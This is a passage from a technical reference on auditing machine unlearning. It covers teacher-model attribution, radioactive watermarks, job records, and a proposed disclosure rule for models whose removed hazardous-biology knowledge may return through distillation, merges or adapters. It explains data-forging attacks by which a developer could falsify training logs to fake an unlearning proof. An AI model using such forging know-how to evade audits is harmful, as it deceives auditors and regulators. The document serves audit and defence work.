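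In controlled experiments, this method ranked the true teacher first among four candidates for all 19 students. It also ranked the true teacher first among ten candidates for seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test with three teachers, 32 training examples were enough to identify each one.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than choosing the most likely one. The researchers required the top candidate to lead the second by a set margin, and required the same result on two sets of prompts. This stricter test confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 controlled students. It succeeded for all 12 students of two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but for only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3.

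To measure false positives, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, the test made no such errors in 19 cases. This doesn't rule out a sizeable error rate, because a true rate of about 15% would produce no errors in 19 independent cases one time in 20. When they set the threshold using only students of other teachers, the test made five errors. An auditor looking for an unknown teacher would have to set the threshold this second way.

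When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method identified none of its students. Unusual instructions to the teacher also weakened the signal. With one such set, the method identified the right teacher for only two of four students, or three after the researchers adjusted the candidate teachers' prompts to match the student's style. In these experiments, each student had one teacher, used in the last stage of training.

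Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to the disputed origins of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and an early Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked near the top of the candidates. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The o1 result is especially weak because OpenAI does not show that model's full reasoning, and the candidates may have learned from each other. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies copied OpenAI's models, among others.

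### Watermarks that survive training

A teacher's owner can make its use easier to detect later by planting a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text the teacher generates. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it remains detectable in a model trained on that text.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it links a chosen trigger to a chosen target. A student that trains on enough of this text learns the link, which serves as a watermark, and the owner checks for it by giving the student the trigger. Ma and colleagues report that a few queries were enough to detect the watermark reliably, with essentially no false alarms. They say most earlier methods relied on statistics about individual tokens and raised enough false alarms that a copier could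 plausibly deny copying.

A student may lose a watermark in later training. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to write watermarked text but did not reliably keep doing so after further fine-tuning. Not finding a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the student never trained on the teacher's text.

The owner also has to add the watermark before generating the data, so this method cannot identify the source of an old, unmarked dataset. A developer who keeps M0 after a removal could watermark all the text M0 generates from then on. If a later model showed the watermark, the developer would know that it had been trained on text from M0.

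### What internal files can establish

Internal files can reveal steps that barely affect a model's behaviour. The most useful are job records, data manifests and hashes of model files. Job records give the time, settings, and input and output files of each program run. Data manifests list the files in a dataset and their sources.

With hashes in the job records, an auditor can work backwards from the release. Every input file should be either the output of an earlier recorded job or a download from a named source. If the developer left the merge out of the records, the file they attached the adapter to would have no recorded origin. The auditor would then know that a step was missing and could use the fitting method to identify it.

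An auditor can also check whether a merge recipe is complete by repeating the listed merge. If the resulting file has the same hash as the original, the listed models fully account for it. If the hashes differ, the auditor should compare the weights instead. Repeating a training run exactly is much harder than repeating a merge.

If adapters are stored in separate files, the settings of the service that runs the model should show which adapters it loads and at what scale. Someone who downloads only the base model cannot check this.

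A manifest may show that a dataset was used in training but not which model wrote it. To identify that model, the auditor needs the record of the job that generated the text. If the teacher belongs to another company, that company's usage logs may help. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for usage out of proportion to a subscription. These signs can suggest that someone is collecting a model's answers, but they do not show which student model later trained on them.

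All of this depends on the developer keeping honest records. A developer can merge two models on a computer that keeps no log, or write a false record afterwards. Giving each file's hash to an outside party when the file is created makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prevent a false entry at the time.

### The hardest omission to detect

The three later steps in the pipeline leave different traces:

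| Omitted step | In the weights | In the outputs | In internal files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with M0 | About half of d is missing | A resemblance to M0, which the auditor would expect anyway | A model file with no recorded origin |
| Old mathematics adapter | A low-rank change, if the auditor has the model from just before | Possibly better mathematics | The adapter file or the service's settings |
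| Instruction data from M0 | Usually no change that identifies the teacher | Better prediction of text from M0 and its close relatives | The dataset and the job that generated it |

The instruction data is the hardest to trace, especially if it avoids the removed subject. A test might correctly indicate that the teacher came from M0's family, but the auditor needs to know whether it was M0 or M1. If the unlearning was good, the two models write nearly the same text on ordinary subjects. The merge also complicates the test, because adding M0's weights would probably make the release better at predicting M0's text even if M0 was never the teacher.

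If the dataset still exists, the auditor can test it directly by comparing the probabilities that M0 and M1 give to each token:

average of log [P_M0(token) / P_M1(token)]

The expected value is the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative, if M0 wrote the text, and zero or below if M1 wrote it. Suppose M0 wrote it and the divergence is only 0.001 per token. For such a small difference, the per-token standard deviation is about √(2 × 0.001), or 0.045. After 18,000 tokens, roughly 180 answers of 100 tokens each, the average would be about three standard errors above zero.

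This calculation assumes that the developer sampled the text at a temperature of 1, left it unedited and kept the prompts. No study appears to have tried the method on an original model and its unlearned version. It cannot work if the two models give identical probabilities, or if the developer has deleted the dataset. If the job records are gone as well, the auditor may be unable to tell whether M0 or M1 was the teacher.

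## What the removal record must disclose

A removal record written at the time can show which model generated the instruction data, even if the dataset and job records no longer exist. The finished weights cannot replace this record, because developers can produce the same weights through different training steps.

### How different data can lead to the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's weights. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the changes that the examples in a batch would each make. Two batches with no examples in common can have the same average, so the resulting weights don't prove which batch was used.

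Suppose a model has a single weight, 1.00, and trains on four examples at a time, changing the weight by the average of the changes each example would make. In one batch, those changes are −0.09, −0.01, −0.03 and −0.03, and the first comes from an example the developer has promised to delete. In another batch, without that example, they are −0.05, −0.04, −0.02 and −0.05. Both batches average −0.04, so either one moves the weight to 0.96. A developer who trained on the first batch could claim to have used the second, and the weight would be consistent with the claim.

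Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. In a real model, millions of weights have to match at once, so the match is only approximate. Large batches make it closer, because their averages vary less:

P(distance from the overall average ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, σ² is the variance of the change that a single example makes, and ε is the tolerance. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 10% of batches of 1,000 examples differ from the overall average by ε or more, and at most 0.1% of batches of 100,000 do. Two batches close to the overall average are also close to each other.

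Many unlearning methods aim for weights close to those of a model retrained without the deleted data. If training on forged batches without that data produces the weights the model already has, the original model meets that standard, and the developer can claim to have removed the data without changing the model.

A training log does not fully prove that a model was trained without a deleted example. The log lists every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one. A verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small tolerance of the recorded checkpoint. A dishonest developer can take the true log and replace the batches that contained the deleted example with others that produce nearly the same checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues did this for a small digit classifier by trying many random batches and keeping the best match. The recomputed weights differed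 from the recorded ones by less than 10⁻⁴, and by about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. On this view, a developer can prove at most that it ran a particular algorithm designed so that outsiders can check it.

### How practical forging is

Later work disputes how easily a developer could forge without detection. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with the differences between honest repeats of a training step. For the digit classifier, honest repeats differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor. Replacing a whole batch produced forging errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones in two common number formats, and 100 times larger in a third, less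 precise format.

Forging a single example was sometimes much harder to detect. In the least precise format, with batches of 100, some forged steps had errors about as large as those in honest steps.

The verifier also has to choose a tolerance. Honest repeats on a different type of processor differed by up to 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest log. Using the original hardware and software with fixed settings removes the difference, but a verifier may not have access to them. The largest network in these tests had 5.7 million weights, so the figures may not hold for a large language model.

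Some theoretical work supports the more optimistic view. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, data points that could pass for a deleted one are so rare that random sampling would almost never find them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a developer carried out an unlearning procedure, with defences against two known forging methods.

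Forging is probably less of a threat when a developer removes a whole subject. The proof by Thudi and colleagues assumes that the replacement data comes from the same distribution as the original, which is not true if the replacement contains no hazardous biology. Hiding the 8% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out would mean replacing about 80 documents in an average batch of 1,000. Suliman and colleagues found that forging errors grew quickly as the share of replaced data increased.

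The basic point still applies to the invented pipeline, even without forgery. An auditor with only the weights could not tell whether the model had been averaged with M0 or its removal adapter had been loaded at half strength.

### Whether testing the release is enough

Someone could accept all this and still see no need for a record, because two models with identical weights behave identically and are equally dangerous, whatever their history. On this view, a developer should test the release and publish the result.

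*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) supports part of this position. It notes that auditors generally can't check definitions of unlearning that compare a model with a retrained one, because the retrained model usually doesn't exist. It instead proposes a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs, and shows that a model that passes and stays useful approximately meets the usual definition.

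The reason for the removal determines whether only the model's behaviour matters. A person who withdraws consent may object to any further use of their data, even if the model never outputs it. The objection to keeping a record is stronger for hazardous biology, because the harm comes from what the model can do.

A test covers only the prompts, training data and settings that the checker tried, and knowing the model's history helps the checker choose better tests. For example, if the record shows that half the removal update is missing, a low score on the removed knowledge is a reason to check whether the merge damaged the model's general abilities. If the score is high, the developer can use the history to find which step to replace. Later developers can use it to see which checkpoints are safe to reuse.

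A removal record needs a test of the finished release as well as the model's history. A developer could use only clean sources after the removal, report every step truthfully, and still release a model in which ordinary fine-tuning has revived dormant knowledge.

### What the EU rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The obligation began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it began. The notice set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of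 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The template covers teacher models more directly than the other rules discussed here. A developer that trained a model on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback, must name that other model if it is on the market. For other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones, the template calls for information about the model, including a general description of its training data, if known, where others need it to exercise their rights or where omitting it would get around the other disclosure requirements.

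The developer in the pipeline would therefore have to report that an internal model wrote the instruction data, but not that this model still had the biology knowledge the developer had removed from M1.

Two exceptions could let a developer leave a teacher model undisclosed. First, the template excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and a developer might put paraphrasing in that category, even though Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases can pass on a teacher's preferences. Second, generated data that someone else has published counts as a public dataset. The developer has to identify such a dataset only if it is large, and does not have to name the model that generated it.

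The template has a field for parent models, called "model dependencies", which applies when a model is a modified version of one already on the EU market. If the developer never released M0, the field doesn't cover the merge with M0. If it did release M0, the entry would be "M0" with or without the merge, because M1 also came from M0. The mathematics adapter's training data belongs in the summary, but the template doesn't require the developer to name the base model it trained the adapter on.

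A second EU document covers more detail, but much of it goes only to regulators. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to keeping the information listed in its *Model Documentation Form*. This includes the main stages of training, the methods and models used to generate synthetic data and, where available, evidence of the model's identity such as a secure hash. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain these entries on request. Companies that build products on the model do not receive them, even though they might revive the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model.

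The form has no question specifically about merges or adapters. A developer could mention a merge under the main stages of training, for which the form recommends 400 words. The form's field for model dependencies has the same limit as the public template.

### What the US rules ask for

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data before they release or substantially modify a generative AI system. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

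Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists all twelve of the law's items. The last is whether the developer used synthetic data generation, and the developer may add what the data was for. For the pipeline, "yes" would be a sufficient answer. The law does not require the developer to name the model that generated the data, and no item covers parent models or adapters.

AB 2013 is in force, but xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued to block it. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company but did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI argued its appeal on 18 November and that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

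US regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from its users. That wording would probably cover a merge that included such a model's weights. It is less clear whether it would cover a student trained only on the model's outputs, because the order does not mention distillation. Anyone enforcing a similar order would need a list of the model's students and merges to know what the company must delete.

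### What the component formats can express

Software companies often publish a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for such lists, can link a model to the data it trained on, and a process to its inputs and outputs. A developer could use these links to show that M0 generated the instruction data and that M1 trained on it. SPDX's *relationshipType_descendantOf*, from the older version 2.1, connects a modified file to the file it came from.

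The format does not require this information. SPDX's *AI* profile has only two conformance requirements, both about licences, so a file could meet them without mentioning any parent model. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a trial version that increases the number of link types from 59 to 76, but SPDX warned that some features might change before the final release.

CycloneDX, a competing format from the security organisation OWASP, has an optional "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors and a model card that can list training datasets. It could also describe all four routes if the developer chose to do so.

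The table shows what each set of rules would reveal about the pipeline if the developer had never released M0.

| | Teacher | Generated data | Merge with M0 | Old adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public template | Information about the internal model | Yes, if made by or for the developer | Not covered | Training data only |
| EU documentation form | Models used to generate data, on request | Yes, with methods on request | Only if the developer lists it as a main stage | Only if the developer lists it as a main stage |
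| California AB 2013 | Not covered | Whether the developer used any | Not covered | Training data only |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of them covers whether a teacher or parent model still had the knowledge that the developer removed, because they focus mainly on copyright, privacy, regulation and software supply chains. A developer could therefore comply with all of them and still leave readers believing that the 28% score describes the release.

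### A proposed disclosure rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, and no law or standard contains it:

**Disclose a step if it brought in weights or training examples from any model that had the removed knowledge, or whose status is unknown.**

Here, "training examples" include text, probabilities and grades, and "weights" include merged checkpoints, running averages and adapters. A model "had the removed knowledge" if it trained on the unwanted material and never went through the removal, or if it regained the knowledge after the removal.

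M1 does not trigger the rule, even though it may have dormant knowledge, because the record already describes the removal of knowledge from M1 and its test results. The same is true of a model built from M1 only if nothing from M0 or another such source has entered it and it still passes the hazard test.

The rule covers knowledge that a later step might import. The developer also has to test every version it releases, including compressed ones, after the last change to catch dormant knowledge that a later step might revive.

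How much the developer should publish depends on the route:

| Route | Treatment | Evidence that knowledge can return | Chance of finding an omitted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that supplied probabilities or grades, or wrote about the removed subject | Always disclose | Strong for material on the subject, limited for other material | Low without the dataset or job records |
| Generated text on other subjects | Disclose with test results | Good for habits, but no experiment shows an unlearned fact returning | Very low |
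| Merge | Always disclose | Strong, though the amount varies widely | Good with both parents' weights, otherwise low |
| Adapter | Disclose with test results | Strong for new adapters on image models, indirect for old ones on language models | High for a separate file, low once merged into the model |
| Any of these, from a source known to lack the knowledge or to have gone through the removal | Log internally | Revival of dormant knowledge only | Depends on job records |

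"Always disclose" means the developer should report the step even if the release passes every test. Merges belong in this group because the evidence is strong and a reader can calculate from the recipe alone how much of the removal update remains. Teachers that supply probabilities also belong there because they have passed on part of a new skill through unrelated data, and the probabilities may no longer exist when an auditor asks for them.

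"Disclose with test results" means the developer should also report how the hazard score changes when the source is replaced with a clean one. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell from "M0 wrote the cooking data" whether the step was harmless or serious. The developer should report the same kind of comparison for an old adapter, since nobody appears to have measured the effect of reusing one on an unlearned language model. If the adapter's training data included the removed subject, the developer should disclose it whatever the test shows.

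The removal record should disclose any use of generated text on other subjects, even if the risk seems weak. The developer can record it in a sentence, whereas an auditor would have great difficulty discovering it later.

Steps in the last row can stay in an internal log, which the developer should be ready to show to an auditor. Publishing them all would make the important entries harder to find.

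### A completed record for the pipeline

Here is a full record for the invented release. The comparison scores come from the eight builds described earlier, and the other details are also invented.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Hazardous biology, defined by forget set version 3 (hash on file) |
| Purpose | To prevent help with biological weapons, including by people who can fine-tune the model |
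| Original model | M0, hash 4f2a…, hazard score 64% |
| Removal | RMU on M0, giving M1, hash 91bc…, hazard score 28% |
| Relearning test on M1 | Score rose to 57% after 200 steps on harmless biology papers; no filtered control available |
| Step 1: instruction tuning | M0 wrote 20,000 answers at temperature 1 with no system prompt. M1 trained on the text only. We removed passages on biology using a keyword search and a classifier. Dataset kept. |
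| Effect of step 1 | Release scores 50.1% if M1 writes the answers instead |
| Step 2: merge | Equal average of the tuned model and M0. Half of the removal update remains. |
| Effect of step 2 | Release scores 30.3% if M1 replaces M0 in the average |
| Step 3: adapter | Mathematics adapter, rank 16, trained on M0 before the removal using problems written by people. Separate file, applied at full scale. |
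| Effect of step 3 | Release scores 30.8% with an adapter trained on M1 |
| Retest after the last step | 51% at 16 bits and 50% at 4 bits, with the public system prompt and the adapter attached |
| Sources of unknown status | None |
| Result | **The removal does not hold in this release.** The 28% score applies only to M1. |
| Date and custody | Completed after the retest; hash of this record lodged with an outside auditor |

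The retest shows that the release has regained nearly two-thirds of the score that M1 lost, mostly through the merge and the adapter together.

In the relearning entry, M1's score more than doubled after training on papers that contained no hazardous biology, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. The unlearning was meant to stop people who can fine-tune the model, so M1 would not have been safe to release either.

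Suppose the developer rebuilds the release using M1 in all three steps, which lowers the score to 28.4%. The developer can then move the three steps to the internal log, because M1 went through the removal. The new public record is shorter, but it still needs the retest and a relearning test on the new release. It should also disclose that the knowledge is probably still in the weights.

A record like this can still be false, but an auditor with the files can check it. The cryptographic proofs discussed above could eventually verify individual training steps, but they would not show that the developer had listed every step.

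### Objections to the rule

Developers may object that the record would expose trade secrets. xAI made a similar complaint about AB 2013, California's training data law, calling training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also says the law violates its First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendment rights, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. But the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give consumers accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

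The proposed rule requires less information about datasets than AB 2013 does. It mainly asks for the identity and status of the models involved. Disclosing that M0 generated some of the data gives a competitor little to copy. The exact merge recipe could be more valuable to one. If so, the public record could state that half of the removal update remains, and an auditor could review the recipe in confidence. The EU already divides information this way between its public template and its documentation form.

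One safety objection is that malicious users could use the record to find releases that have regained dangerous knowledge. Keeping the result secret would offer little protection, though, because anyone who can use a model can run a published hazard test on it. It is better to complete the record before release and fix the model if the removal has failed.

A developer that used another company's model as a teacher through an online service can't inspect the teacher's weights or find out what it was trained on, and the company may update the model without changing its name. The rule therefore treats a teacher whose status is unknown as if it had the removed knowledge. The developer should disclose the model's name, the version the service reported, the dates of use and the system prompt. It can also run the hazard test on the teacher. A high score would show that the teacher has the knowledge,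 but a low score wouldn't show that it lacks it, because the teacher might have refused to answer or been through unlearning itself.

The rule still allows small developers to use an outside teacher, though it may seem harsh on them because they often have no alternative to such services. They should disclose this use and, for text on other subjects, compare the result with a build that used a cleaner source. If they can't afford that comparison, they should say so and publish the retest of the release.

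Ancestry can also go back several generations, since M0 may have learned from an older model, which may have learned from several others. The developer can stop tracing a line at the first model that had the removed knowledge, because that model already triggers the rule and its ancestors would not change the answer. The developer has to look further back only to claim that a source is clean. If the developer cannot trace a line further, it writes "unknown". If an ancestor has its own removal record for the same knowledge, linking to that record is enough. Under the EU template, the developer of a modified model similarly describes its own additions and links to the earlier summary.

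The remaining objection is that a developer may make hundreds of small changes, most of which seem immaterial. Both the EU template and AB 2013 use materiality to decide when some changes require an update. For a removal record, materiality would be a poor test if the developer applied it to one step at a time, because the merge and the adapter in the pipeline each looked harmless alone. The amount of training doesn't indicate the risk either, since Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's lost score with five examples.

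A developer can show by calculation that some contributions are negligible. For example, if a running average starts at M0 with a decay rate of 0.999, M0's direct share after 10,000 steps is about 0.005%. An internal log entry with that figure should be enough. The developer can automate such entries for other small steps and run the hazard test once on the finished release instead of after every change. If the score has risen, the developer can use the log to identify which steps to investigate.
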